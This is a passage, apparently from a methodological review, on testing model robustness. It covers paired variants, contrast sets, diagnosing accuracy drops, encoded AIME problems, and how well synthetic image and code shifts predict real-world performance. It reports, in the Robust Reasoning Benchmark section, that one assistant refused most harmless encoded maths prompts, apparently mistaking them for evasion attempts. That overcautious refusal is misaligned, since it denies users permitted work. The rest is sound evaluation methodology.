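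The second test is a directional test in which the tester knows the exact new answer. In code, a pair might be a vulnerable program and its corrected version. The edits should be about the same size and of the same kind, or a model could tell them apart by how much of the text changed. They should also be as small as possible, so that any misleading features of the source item stay in place.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, made the answer-changing half of such pairs for ten datasets. People who knew a dataset well, usually its creators, made small edits to its test items, most of which changed the right answer. The edited versions of one source item form a contrast set. A model passes only if it gets the source item and every edited version right. This is worst-case accuracy over a family whose members can have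 different right answers. The table shows four of the results, for leading models of the time.

| Task | Source items | Edited items | Whole sets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8% |
| Questions about a passage, with arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |
| Whether a sentence fits two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1% |
| Which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3% |

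The last row compares sentences like "They demanded talks with local US commanders", where the phrase beginning "with" belongs to "talks", with sentences like "They demanded talks with great urgency", where it belongs to "demanded". If the program's successes on the two versions had been independent, it would have got both right about 0.647 × 0.460 = 30% of the time. It got both right only 17.3% of the time, which suggests that it often gave both versions the same structure. For the film reviews, the same calculation gives 79%, close to the actual 77.8%, so those results show no such sign of a fixed preference.

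To check whether the edited items were harder, Gardner and colleagues answered some of them themselves, with no one answering their own edits. Their score fell by 0.4 points on film reviews. On a test of what pronouns and names refer to, it fell by 6.8 points, compared with 15.1 for the model, so extra difficulty may explain part of the model's drop on that task.

Most edits took one to three minutes, but they are hard to automate. To edit an input so that its correct answer reliably changes, a program usually has to work out the correct answer, which is the task being tested. Gardner and colleagues also stress that contrast sets can expose faults but can't rule them out. A model may pass every edit the experts thought of and still fail on another.

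### When the old method no longer works

A change of answer does not always require a change of method. In Huang and colleagues' edited competition problems, the original method still worked after the easier edits but not after the harder ones. Both kinds of edited problem were nearly equally close to the originals in wording. When the researchers searched for the original most similar to each edited problem, the true source almost always came first for both kinds.

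Every answer had changed, so a model that gave the old answer had clearly missed something. Such errors were uncommon. OpenAI's o1-mini gave the old answer in none of its 14 errors on the easier edits and in 9 of its 60 errors on the harder ones. For 15 of the 18 models, all from 2024 or earlier, old answers made up less than 10% of the errors on the harder edits.

Counting old answers misses subtler cases, however. One source item asks for all integers n that satisfy

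⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The only solution is 5. The harder version replaces the 4 with 9 and the 2 in n/2 with 3, and asks only for the smallest solution, which is 10. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini gave several solutions, including 13 as well as 10. It had worked through the new equation but answered the old request, and a search for the answer 5 would not have caught this.

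Huang and colleagues also showed models the source item and its worked solution before asking about an edited version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 58.4% to 83.2% on the easier edits, but only from 38.7% to 49.5% on the harder ones. With the example, o1-mini got 24 of the harder edits right that it had missed without it, but also missed 24 that it had previously got right. Some of those changes may be run-to-run noise, but a worked example can plausibly mislead a model when the original method almost works.

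*RIDE* (2025) extends this approach to newer models. It rewrites maths problems to make them harder. The 23 models tested, including GPT-5, lost an average of 21.7% of their original accuracy. As with the harder edits, greater difficulty alone could explain the loss.

### Recall or reasoning

In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used both halves of the pair to investigate memorisation. They had found that some language models could answer grade-school maths problems without writing any reasoning. The models had either worked out the answers internally or remembered them from training.

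The researchers took the problems that a model had answered correctly in at least one of ten attempts without written reasoning. They made two variants of each. One changed a single number, which should change the answer, and the other reworded and reordered the problem but kept its meaning. They tested three models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters in 11 languages. These are the results for the largest model in English, again counting a problem if any of ten attempts matched:

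| Variant and answer counted | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One number changed: old answer | 32% | 20% |
| Paraphrase: right answer | 81% | 99% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models recall some answers but mostly work them out. The first row needs a correction, because about 10% of the number changes did not change the answer. If the model gave the old answer to all of those, it gave it to about (0.32 − 0.10)/0.90 = 24% of the valid variants without written reasoning and 11% with it. Some of these old answers may not be recall either, since a model can reach one through an arithmetic mistake. When the model gave a different answer, that answer was not necessarily right, so scoring the new answers as well would have made the test much stronger.

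A right answer to a paraphrase does not rule out recall, because a model that remembers a problem may recognise it in other words. The drop to 81% also does not show that rewording lowered the model's performance. A problem that the model solves on one attempt in ten will pass the selection with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, and has the same chance of passing a second time without any edit. Repeating the unchanged problems would show how much of the drop is due to chance.

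### Reading the pair together

Suppose a model gets the source item right and both variants are valid. If it either gives the new right answer to the answer-changing variant or repeats the old one, there are four possible outcomes:

| | New right answer to the changed problem | Old answer to the changed problem |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the preserving variant | Consistent with using the target property | Excessive invariance |
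| Wrong on the preserving variant | Excessive sensitivity | Probably following another feature |

The top left cell is the result a tester hopes for, but it covers only these two changes. The model may still be using another feature that happened to change along with the target property.

In the top right cell, the model kept its answer after both edits. It may have recalled the answer, overlooked the edits or relied on a feature that neither changed. The model would pass a test that checked only for invariance.

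Models in the bottom left cell react to edits that should not affect the answer. If there are only two possible answers, a model that switches its answer after every edit always falls in this cell, so its success on the changed problem means little. The tester should also check whether the preserving variant was harder than the source item.

The grass detector falls in the bottom right cell. If the tester moves the cow to a beach, the detector outputs "no cow", and if the tester removes the cow from the pasture, it still outputs "cow". The output should change only in the second case, but it changes only in the first because it depends on the grass. Run-to-run noise can produce the same pattern on a single item, so the tester should look for it across many items.

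If a problem has more than two possible answers, a model can also give a new wrong answer to the changed version. It has then reacted to the edit but failed to work out the consequence. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) reports that language models often mishandle a small but pivotal wording change even when they notice it. New wrong answers need a separate column in the results, because the model may simply find the changed problem hard.

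The tester should report the number of items in every cell, since separate pass rates can fail to show how many items pass both tests. Suppose two models each pass 90 of 100 preserving variants and 80 of 100 answer-changing ones. One might pass both tests on 80 items and the other on only 70.

A single combined label loses even more information. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) describes a scheme that compares a model's accuracy on a problem with its accuracy on seven kinds of rewrite. Six preserve the answer, and the seventh adds a contradiction, so the correct response is that there is no solution. If accuracy drops by at least 25 percentage points on any kind of rewrite, the scheme labels the model's success on that problem "spurious". A model that fails because of a typing error can therefore get the same label as one that misses a contradiction, although they have opposite faults.

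## Finding out why a model failed

A lower score on valid variants does not reveal its own cause. The model may have memorised the source items, run out of room to answer or refused to try. A tester can narrow this down in five steps:

1. Sort the outputs into right answers, wrong answers, refusals, format errors and truncated outputs (those that hit a length limit).
2. Change one feature of the input and keep the rest fixed.
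3. Vary the strength of the change.
4. Cross it with a second feature, so that every combination of the two occurs.
5. Add a control that has the same length, or takes the same work to decode, but lacks the suspected cause.

### Sorting the outputs

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 source items right. On their variants it gives 62 right answers and 8 wrong ones, refuses 18 times and hits the length limit 12 times. Accuracy has fallen by 28 points, but wrong answers are no more common than before. Of the 70 answers the model completed, 89% are right. A report should give this figure alongside the full counts, because the unanswered problems may have been the hardest. If the model had completed everything, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 62% to 92%.

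The tester can rerun truncated outputs with a higher limit, read outputs with format errors by hand, and reword the instructions around a refused problem to see whether the model complies.

*REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) gave models several competition problems in one prompt and sorted their failures this way. DeepSeek-R1 mostly failed by skipping questions or reasoning wrongly. For Light-R1-7B, a much smaller model, endless repetition and truncated outputs together made up 48.9% of failures. Raising the output limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens barely changed the models' accuracy. A model stuck in a loop will fail at any limit, so a truncated output does not always mean the limit was too low.

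The model's written reasoning can also provide clues. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 rate the reasoning behind answers, and it gave lower ratings for edited questions than for unedited ones. They caution that such shifts in reasoning quality may have little effect on accuracy, so worse reasoning on a variant may not be why the model answered it wrongly.

### One feature at a time

Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, carried out most of the remaining steps on GSM8K. They inserted irrelevant sentences, with or without numbers, into the problems, adding from one sentence to twice as many as the original problem had. The table gives the accuracy of o3, from 2025, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from 2024.

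| Inserted text | o3 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 94.1% |
| One sentence, no numbers | 97.0% | 94.0% |
| One sentence, with numbers | 95.7% | 84.5% |
| Twice the problem's sentences, no numbers | 96.7% | 90.2% |
| Twice the problem's sentences, with numbers | 93.9% | 67.3% |

For the smaller model, sentences with numbers did more harm than sentences without them. The difference was nearly 10 points with one sentence and 23 with the largest amount of text. The effect of the numbers depended on the amount of text, which is called an interaction between the two features. A tester who had varied only one of them would have missed it.

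Sun and colleagues conclude that the models are extremely sensitive to numerical information. But their sentences with numbers came from other GSM8K problems, while those without came from a list of 20 general facts. Text that looks like part of a maths problem may have misled the models, whether or not it contained a number. A tester could separate these two explanations by using the GSM8K sentences twice, once as they are and once with "some" or "a few" in place of each number.

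### Five rival explanations

Once the variants have passed their validity checks, most drops have one or more of these causes:

| Possible cause | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Memorised items | The gap disappears on newly written problems, because the model no longer does better on the source items |
| A feature that only accompanied the answer | Changing that feature alone changes the model's answers, on new problems as well |
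| Unfamiliar tokens | Edits of the same size do no harm if they leave the tokens familiar |
| Added workload | An unrelated task of the same size lowers the score just as much, even with the problem in its original wording |
| A different reading of the request | The model correctly answers some other question, and a clearer instruction restores the score |

**Memorised items.** Sun and colleagues also deleted the final question from each problem, and the models still gave the expected answer 20% to 37% of the time. They take this as a sign of memorisation, but many of the missing questions are easy to guess. If Josh buys a house, repairs it and raises its value, the obvious question is how much profit he made. Deleting the final question from newly written problems would show how often guessing succeeds and give a baseline for the paired tests of recall described earlier.

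Other researchers try to make recall useless. In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Korgul and colleagues (2025) disguised the spelling in linguistics olympiad puzzles so that a model could not draw on what it knew of the language. *SynthWorlds* describes two collections of documents with the same structure, one about the real world and one about an invented world where knowledge of real facts is no help. If a model reasons equally well in both, any advantage in the real world should come from recall.

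**Unfamiliar tokens.** A model may fail because a term is an unfamiliar string of letters, or because it is a familiar word used with the wrong meaning. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) compares the two. The models had to use a game's written rules to predict its state several steps ahead. Replacing terms in the rules with random strings hurt performance less than replacing them with ordinary words whose meanings conflicted with the rules, so the unfamiliarity of the tokens was not the main difficulty.

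Typing errors are a harder case, because they break words into unusual tokens and also make the prompt longer. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, added controls for length. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024, five versions of 500 GSM8K problems:

| Version | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 59 | 69.4% |
| Fillers such as "um" | 63 | 68.6% |
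| Neutral words | 62 | 66.2% |
| Letters replaced by neighbours on the keyboard | 62 | 64.2% |
| Adjacent letters swapped | 62 | 68.2% |

The keyboard errors lowered the score by 2 points more than neutral words of the same length did, a difference of ten problems. The swapped letters broke up words just as much as the keyboard errors but lowered the score less than the neutral words did. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the swapped-letter result does not fit their explanation. They rely instead on a statistical analysis of 4,160 examples, in which broken-up words predicted failure better than added length did.

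Some of their variants are also invalid. If a swap turns 48 into 84, the result is still a plausible number, and a reader can't recover the original. In another analysis, of problems that models had first solved, 77% of the answers became wrong when a swap hit a number and 33% when it did not. The 77% figure is weak evidence of how models handle odd tokens, because swapping digits can change the problem itself. A tester should protect the numbers and measure again, though the 33% figure suggests that a substantial loss would remain.

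A model may appear to fail because it interpreted the request differently from how the researchers intended. In one of Sun and colleagues' variants, a question about how many unmanned ruined castles there are in Scotland is followed by sentences about a payment plan and some paintball guns. OpenAI's o3 correctly worked out that there were 44 castles, then calculated the total cost of the payment plan and counted the guns. Sun and colleagues see this as a failure to filter out irrelevant information, but o3 may have interpreted the prompt as a request to work everything out. Adding "Answer only the question about castles" to the prompt would help to show which explanation is right.

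### The Robust Reasoning Benchmark

The Robust Reasoning Benchmark, from April 2026, shows how much depends on these distinctions. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, took problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions and disguised the text in 13 ways:

| Group | Encodings |
|---|---|
| Substitution | "Not not" before numbers and adjectives; words replaced by opposites; words put in wrappers, such as "3(prime)" for "prime" |
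| Interleaving | Two problems alternating by line, by word or by character, of which the model must solve one |
| Reversal | The order of the sentences, of the words, or of the letters in each word |
| Grids | Text in a zigzag, around the edge of a rectangle, or snaking back and forth along the rows or the columns |

To check that the encodings lost no information, the researchers wrote a Python script for each rule that turned the encoded text back into the original. Reversing a formula can put a backslash in front of the letter b, which some software treats as a command to delete a character. The researchers inserted spaces to prevent this, and made the same changes to the unencoded problems so that these changes could not explain any difference in scores.

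Every encoded problem came with an explanation of its rule, except those using "not not", which needs no key. Golikov and colleagues prompted the models to decode the text and then solve the problem. They tested three commercial models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and five open-weight models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Each commercial model attempted every problem 8 times, and each open-weight model 16 times.

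GPT-5.4's score fell by only 3% on average across the encodings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 8%. The open-weight models' scores fell by up to 54% on average, and some models scored zero on some encodings. Substitutions had little effect on any model's score, while reversals and grids lowered the open-weight models' scores the most.

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, about as much as the weakest open-weight models, but for a different reason. It refused most of the prompts that involved rearranging characters. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters mistook the encodings for attempts to get round its rules. A tester could check this by rewording the instructions, or by asking Claude to decode harmless sentences that contain no maths problem. A refusal is as bad as a mistake for someone who needs an answer, but it provides no evidence about the model's mathematical ability. The benchmark's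 main chart shades refusals and failed answers the same way, so it doesn't show how many there were of each.

Truncation affected the open-weight models. Outputs could contain at most 32,000 tokens, and any that reached the limit counted as failures. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens on text arranged around a rectangle and got nothing right, so many of those outputs probably hit the limit. Qwen3-30B averaged 13,000 tokens on text snaking along the columns and got about 1% right. With that average, at most 13/32 of its outputs, or 41%, could have reached the limit, even if the rest were empty. At least 58% of its attempts therefore ended before the limit without a right answer, so truncation cannot be the main explanation for its failures on this task.

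### Is an encoded problem equally hard?

Golikov and colleagues argue that their encodings keep the difficulty constant. The numbers, the logic and the answer are unchanged, the prompt gives the rule, and a person with pen and paper could recover the text exactly. They contrast this with benchmarks that change the numbers in a problem, where a failure could come from harder arithmetic. They think a model that can really reason should be able to carry out the simple mechanical step of recovering the text before it starts on the problem.

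The objection is that the mechanical step is itself work, and every character is a chance to slip. Suppose a problem has 500 characters and a model copies each one correctly with probability 0.999. It will recover the whole text without a mistake with probability

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61.

If the model solves 90% of the problems it decodes perfectly and none of the others, it will score 55%, a loss of 35 points with no change in its mathematical ability. In practice some decoding errors would be harmless, but a wrong digit often changes the answer.

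The results fit this objection. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text snaked along the rows and 65% when it snaked along the columns, although the mathematics was identical. Along the rows, the lines alternate between ordinary and backwards text, whereas along the columns the model has to collect each word one letter at a time from different lines.

People find disguised material harder too. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen (2026) changed the variable names or rearranged the steps of short programs without changing their output, then asked people to predict that output. People generally took longer and tended to make more mistakes than with the original programs, although some renamed Python programs were no harder. Golikov and colleagues report no comparable test of their encodings on people.

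The objection is right about the task as a whole. The encodings preserve the answer and the difficulty of the mathematics, but the model has to do more to reach the same answer. Three further conditions would show how much of each loss came from decoding:

- The model decodes the text but does not solve the problem, and a program compares the result with the original.
- The model decodes an unrelated passage of the same length, then solves a problem in plain text.
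- The model receives the encoded problem with the plain version beside it.

If a model fails mainly in the first condition, it cannot read the text reliably. If it decodes well but loses accuracy in the second, the extra work of decoding is interfering with its problem-solving. A loss in the third would mean that the strange text distracts the model even when it doesn't need to decode it. Until somebody runs such controls, the losses in open-weight models show only that these models are bad at decoding and solving together, which is not enough to establish Golikov and colleagues' conclusion that the models' reasoning is overfitted to standard formatting.

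### Several ordinary problems in one prompt

The researchers ran one follow-up without any encoding. They put several unrelated AIME problems into a single prompt, told the model to solve them all, and scored only the last one. They raised the token limit to 128,000 and reported how many outputs reached it. All five open-weight models did worse on the last problem when others came before it. The commercial models held up better, though the researchers tested them only on prompts with one or four problems.

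Golikov and colleagues attribute the decline to diluted attention. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model decides how much each earlier token should influence the next one. If A(t, j) is the weight that token t gives to an earlier token j, the weights for each t add up to 1, and the share that goes to a region R of the text is

the sum of A(t, j) over all j in R.

While three of the open-weight models were solving the last of four problems, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in their middle and late layers went to the first three problems and their solutions. The researchers argue that old reasoning interferes with new reasoning.

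The follow-up rules out decoding as the cause of the decline it found, but the attention figures are much weaker evidence. If the four solutions are equally long, the first three make up at least three quarters of what the model has written while it works on the fourth, so evenly spread attention would put at least 75% there. The figure of 16.5% therefore suggests that the model mostly ignored the old problems. The researchers also did not compare attention in successful and failed attempts, or change the attention to see whether the answers improved.

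In their study of typing errors, Zhu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B misspelt problems and replaced its attention weights with those from the correctly spelt versions. This lowered its accuracy further. Restoring the correct tokens recovered 56% of the lost accuracy, and restoring both tokens and attention weights recovered 71%. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 100 problems, but they show that attention to the right place is of little use if the content there is damaged.

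There is better evidence that attention can matter in a simpler task. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked small models for the code. The share of attention on the right statement depends on its score s* and the scores sⱼ of all the other tokens:

e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + sum of e^(sⱼ)).

Suppose the right statement is a single token with a score of 10. Among a thousand irrelevant tokens with scores of 0, it gets 96% of the attention, but adding one rival that also scores 10 cuts its share to 49%. The experiment followed this pattern. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time with 8,000 to 32,000 tokens of neutral text. Its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when other statements of the same form, some of which gave a different code for the river, replaced the neutral text. Attention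 on the right statement also predicted failure far better than length did.

It is unclear whether three finished maths problems compete with a fourth in this way, since none of them offers a rival answer to it. A control with neutral text of the same length would help, but it needs care. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) describes hiding the added text from the model's attention while keeping the question equally far from the evidence. Accuracy still fell, which seemed to show that length alone was harmful. Liu found that Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 46 points on the code task when 32,000 tokens of neutral text were hidden, but none when the same text was visible. Hiding text leaves a kind of gap that models do not encounter in training, so this control introduces a problem of its own.

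Another explanation for the follow-up result is that models reason less about a problem when other material surrounds it. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, one of the five open-weight models Golikov and colleagues used, on olympiad problems presented singly and in pairs. In pairs, its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%, and its reasoning per problem shrank from about 24,000 tokens to 17,000. Adding irrelevant passages from Shakespeare had a similar effect.

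To isolate the cause, Rodionov and colleagues took solutions by another model, Qwen3-32B, cut off the last 64 tokens and let the model continue. It ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time with no added text, and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text in front of the same unfinished solutions. With the added text, it was also less likely to write words such as "wait" that often introduce a check. Since the unfinished solutions were identical, the added text must have caused the difference. The researchers do not know how, but diluted attention could be part of the answer.

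Skipping questions may also have contributed. Pan and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 often did this, and that its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems fell from 81.7% when asked one at a time to 52.5% when asked in groups of two to five. Grouping made no difference on the much easier GSM8K problems. In *Reasoning Under Constraint*, Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025) found that the average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and o1 across 13 mostly easier benchmarks rose from 75.0% to 78.2% when the models received 15 questions at once. Outputs that used up their token budget counted as wrong, so part of the gain may come from single questions on which the models kept reasoning until the budget ran out.

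The follow-up therefore shows that these open-weight models do worse on a hard problem after solving others in the same prompt. It does not show whether attention, reduced effort or skipped questions caused the drop, and it cannot show that the same thing caused the failures on encoded problems.

Golikov and colleagues propose that future models periodically clear their old reasoning and continue from a summary. Testing this would require another control, because a reset both shortens the text and changes its content. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) describes a suitable one, in which the model continues from a word-for-word copy of its latest reasoning, with the same length limit as the summary. If the copy works as well as the summary, the benefit comes from having less text, but if the summary works better, its content matters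 too.

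## Whether a result holds on real data and after training on similar variants

A tester who has traced a drop in accuracy to its cause knows how the model handles altered inputs, but not whether the result predicts performance on the naturally varying, unaltered inputs that most users will send. The developer may also later train the model on the same or similar alterations, which may change what the test result means.

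### Altered photographs and naturally different ones

Much of the evidence on natural data comes from image classifiers of 2020 and 2021. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They call a shift in the data synthetic if it comes from modifying existing pictures, and natural if the pictures are unmodified but come from a different source. One of their natural test sets was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that three of them had helped collect by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.

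More accurate models usually do better on every test, so Taori and colleagues corrected for this. They fitted a curve, β, to the results of standard models. It gives the accuracy on the new data that we would expect from a model with a given accuracy on ordinary pictures. A model's effective robustness is its distance above the curve:

ρ(f) = a₂(f) − β(a₁(f)),

where a₁ is accuracy on ordinary pictures and a₂ is accuracy on the new data. Suppose one model scores 80% on ordinary pictures and 75% on the new ones, and another scores 90% and 76%. If standard models with those ordinary scores usually get 70% and 80% on the new data, the first model has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second −4, although the second scores higher on both tests.

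Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to noise, blur and similar damage correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For tiny pixel changes chosen to mislead the model, the correlation was −0.05. Only training on much more data helped on several natural test sets, and it did not always work. At best, it reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

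Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained a ResNet-50 with two kinds of augmentation. AugMix blends simple changes such as shifts and colour effects, and DeepAugment passes each picture through a deliberately disrupted image-processing network. They then tested the classifier on synthetic blur, on 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, and on ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. The table shows the error rates.

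| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | With both augmentations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 23.9% | 24.2% |
| Synthetic blur | 65% | 45% |
| Real blurry photographs | 58.7% | 51.7% |
| ImageNet-R | 63.9% | 53.2% |

The error rate on ordinary photographs hardly changed, so better ordinary accuracy can't explain the gains on real pictures. The synthetic test was a fair guide to which training methods helped, but it greatly overstated how much they helped. The gain was 20 points on synthetic blur and only 7 on real blur.

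The same methods barely helped with some other natural shifts. A classifier trained on pictures of shop fronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada had an error rate of 27.2% on new pictures from those countries and 56.7% on pictures from France. AugMix lowered the error rate on the French pictures only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%.

The two teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Taori and colleagues also found an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R for AugMix combined with DeepAugment. Their low correlations come from ImageNetV2, a set of ordinary photographs collected in much the same way as the originals. Hendrycks and colleagues found their gains on pictures with unusual textures or blur, which resemble the effects of these augmentations. Taori and colleagues allow that a specific synthetic shift might predict a specific natural one, even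 though an average over many kinds does not. A test with synthetic blur therefore gives reasonable evidence about blurry photographs, but little evidence about photographs of shops in France.

### How much ordinary accuracy already predicts

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on out-of-distribution data. On many pairs of datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a line after the researchers rescaled both axes. R² measures the fit, from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for a perfect line. It was 0.996 for ImageNetV2, 0.984 for satellite pictures from later years, and 0.990 for synthetic fog on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

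The researchers explain the line with a simple model. Let the points of two classes scatter around the centres μ and −μ with spread σ, and let a classifier with weights θ assign a point x to a class by the sign of θ·x. Its accuracy is Φ(m), where

m = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

and Φ(m) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below m. Now let the data shift, so that the centres become ±(αμ + βΔ) and the spread becomes γσ. Here β is just a number, and Δ is a random direction. The new accuracy is

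Φ( (α/γ)m + βθ·Δ / (γσ‖θ‖) ).

If the data have many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to θ, so the second term is close to zero. The shift therefore multiplies m by the same factor, α/γ, for every classifier. If that factor is 0.7, a classifier with m = 1 falls from 84.1% to 75.8%, and one with m = 2 falls from 97.7% to 91.9%. Plotting m after the shift against m before it, instead of plotting the accuracies, gives a straight line.

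This argument requires the shift to be independent of the models. Searching for variants that a particular model gets wrong makes the shift depend on that model, so accuracy on those variants may not follow the line. Extra training data can also break the pattern, because it may contain information about the shift.

Synthetic fog gives a very good fit, so once a few models have established the line, testing another model of the same kind on fog adds little. Its ordinary accuracy already predicts the result. A transformation reveals more about the differences between models when their scores depart from the line, as they did for plain random noise on CIFAR-10, where R² was 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93.

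Results on a natural shift can also depart from the line. On slides of breast tissue, models that were about 95% accurate on familiar hospitals scored between 50% (chance) and 95% at a new hospital. Strong augmentation reduced this variation but did not remove it. The relation can even reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that when training data has wrong labels and many irrelevant features, models with higher ordinary accuracy can do worse on out-of-distribution data.

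A strong line is also compatible with the differences that D'Amour and colleagues found among their 50 copies of one network. Miller and colleagues plotted models with a wide range of accuracies, but the 50 copies had nearly the same ordinary accuracy, so the line can't predict which of them will fail.

### Matching the transformation to the expected change

In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) separated three kinds of shift that most natural datasets mix together. For example, a classifier meant to recognise shapes of any colour might be trained on data where most hearts are red, where red shapes are rare, or where there are no red shapes. It is then tested on data where every combination of shape and colour is equally common. The researchers trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 training methods on six image datasets.

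No method was best in every case. When a feature was correlated with the label in the training data, the best method used a generative network to vary that feature in the training images. When some values of the feature were rare, pretraining on ImageNet worked best. Augmentation helped when it varied a feature that differed between training and test data. Random colour changes were essential on two datasets of simple objects but harmful on images of cells. Results also depended on which feature the model had to recognise. On one dataset, recognising shapes in unseen colours was difficult, but every method could recognise colours on unseen shapes perfectly.

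These training results also matter when choosing tests. Passing a colour test is useful evidence if colour will vary in use, but the model may still fail on images from a new camera angle.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared synthetic and real bad weather more directly. They tested models that assign every pixel of a street scene to a category such as road or car, all trained on ordinary street scenes. They measured the models' performance on synthetically damaged scenes and on real photographs taken in bad conditions, then calculated the correlation between the two across models.

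| Synthetic change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 kinds | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, so a tester can't rely on a filter's name to tell which real conditions it best predicts. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic damage is a reliable proxy on average. But they correlated raw scores, so some of the 0.76 correlation may be due to better models doing better on everything. Taori and colleagues' method would remove that effect.

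All these studies concern images. Taori and colleagues mention earlier language research that also found limited transfer between artificial and natural word substitutions, but it predates current language models. Someone testing a current language model should collect some naturally varied inputs and check directly whether results on artificial variants carry over to them.

### Training on the transformations

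If renaming variables confuses a model, the obvious remedy is to rename variables in its training data. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) devised two procedures to test what such training achieves. They applied both to six code models that judge whether a function contains a security flaw, including CodeBERT and UniXcoder.

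The first procedure uses a set of preserving transformations. For each one, the tester trains one copy of the model on unaltered code and another on code altered by that transformation. The tester then runs the second copy on test code altered in the same way, and on test code altered by each of the other transformations. Risse and Böhme used eleven transformations, including renaming a function, adding comments, inserting code that never runs and reordering a function's parameters. Reordering parameters would break any code that calls the function unless that code changed too, but it does not change whether the function itself contains a flaw, which is the target property here.

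They ran the procedure on two collections of C and C++ code, measuring accuracy on the first and the F1 score on the second. The F1 score combines the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable with the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags. The table shows the average change, in points out of 100, from the score of a model trained and tested on unaltered code.

| Training code | Test code | First collection | Second collection |
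|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Transformed | −2.5 | −4.3 |
| Transformed | Transformed in the same way | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Transformed | Transformed in a different way | −3.2 | −5.9 |

Training on the same transformation recovered, on average, about two thirds of each model's loss. Training on a different transformation made the average loss larger than it was with no special training, although two of the six models did slightly better on the second collection. A developer who tested only the transformation used in training would have concluded that the problem was mostly solved.

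In another experiment, Risse and Böhme trained on a random mixture of all the transformations except the one being tested, which recovered part of the lost performance. This recovery can't all be attributed to a general ability to ignore irrelevant changes, because some of the transformations were similar. For example, a model tested on one kind of added comment had seen another kind in training.

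The averages are small partly because some transformations, such as adding blank space, hardly affected any model. Others had a much larger effect. For example, adding an extra function and a call to it lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 18.1 points, depending on the model.

### Vulnerable programs and their fixes

The second procedure tests whether a model's prediction changes when the correct label does. Risse and Böhme collected about 13,100 functions labelled as vulnerable and the developers' fixed version of each. Models trained on the standard data averaged 65.7% accuracy on the standard test but only 43.4% on these pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Because half the functions in the pairs are vulnerable and half are fixed, an accuracy below 50% means that the models flagged the fixed versions more often than the vulnerable ones.

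Some of the labels are wrong, however. The researchers inspected 100 functions labelled as vulnerable and found that 68 were, 23 were not, and 9 were too hard to decide in ten minutes. If a function was never vulnerable, its "fixed" version probably isn't either, so a perfect detector would give both the same answer and be marked wrong on one. It would score between 84% (0.68 + 0.32/2) and 88.5% (0.77 + 0.23/2), depending on how many of the undecided functions are vulnerable. Both figures are far above 43.4%, so bad labels can't explain the result.

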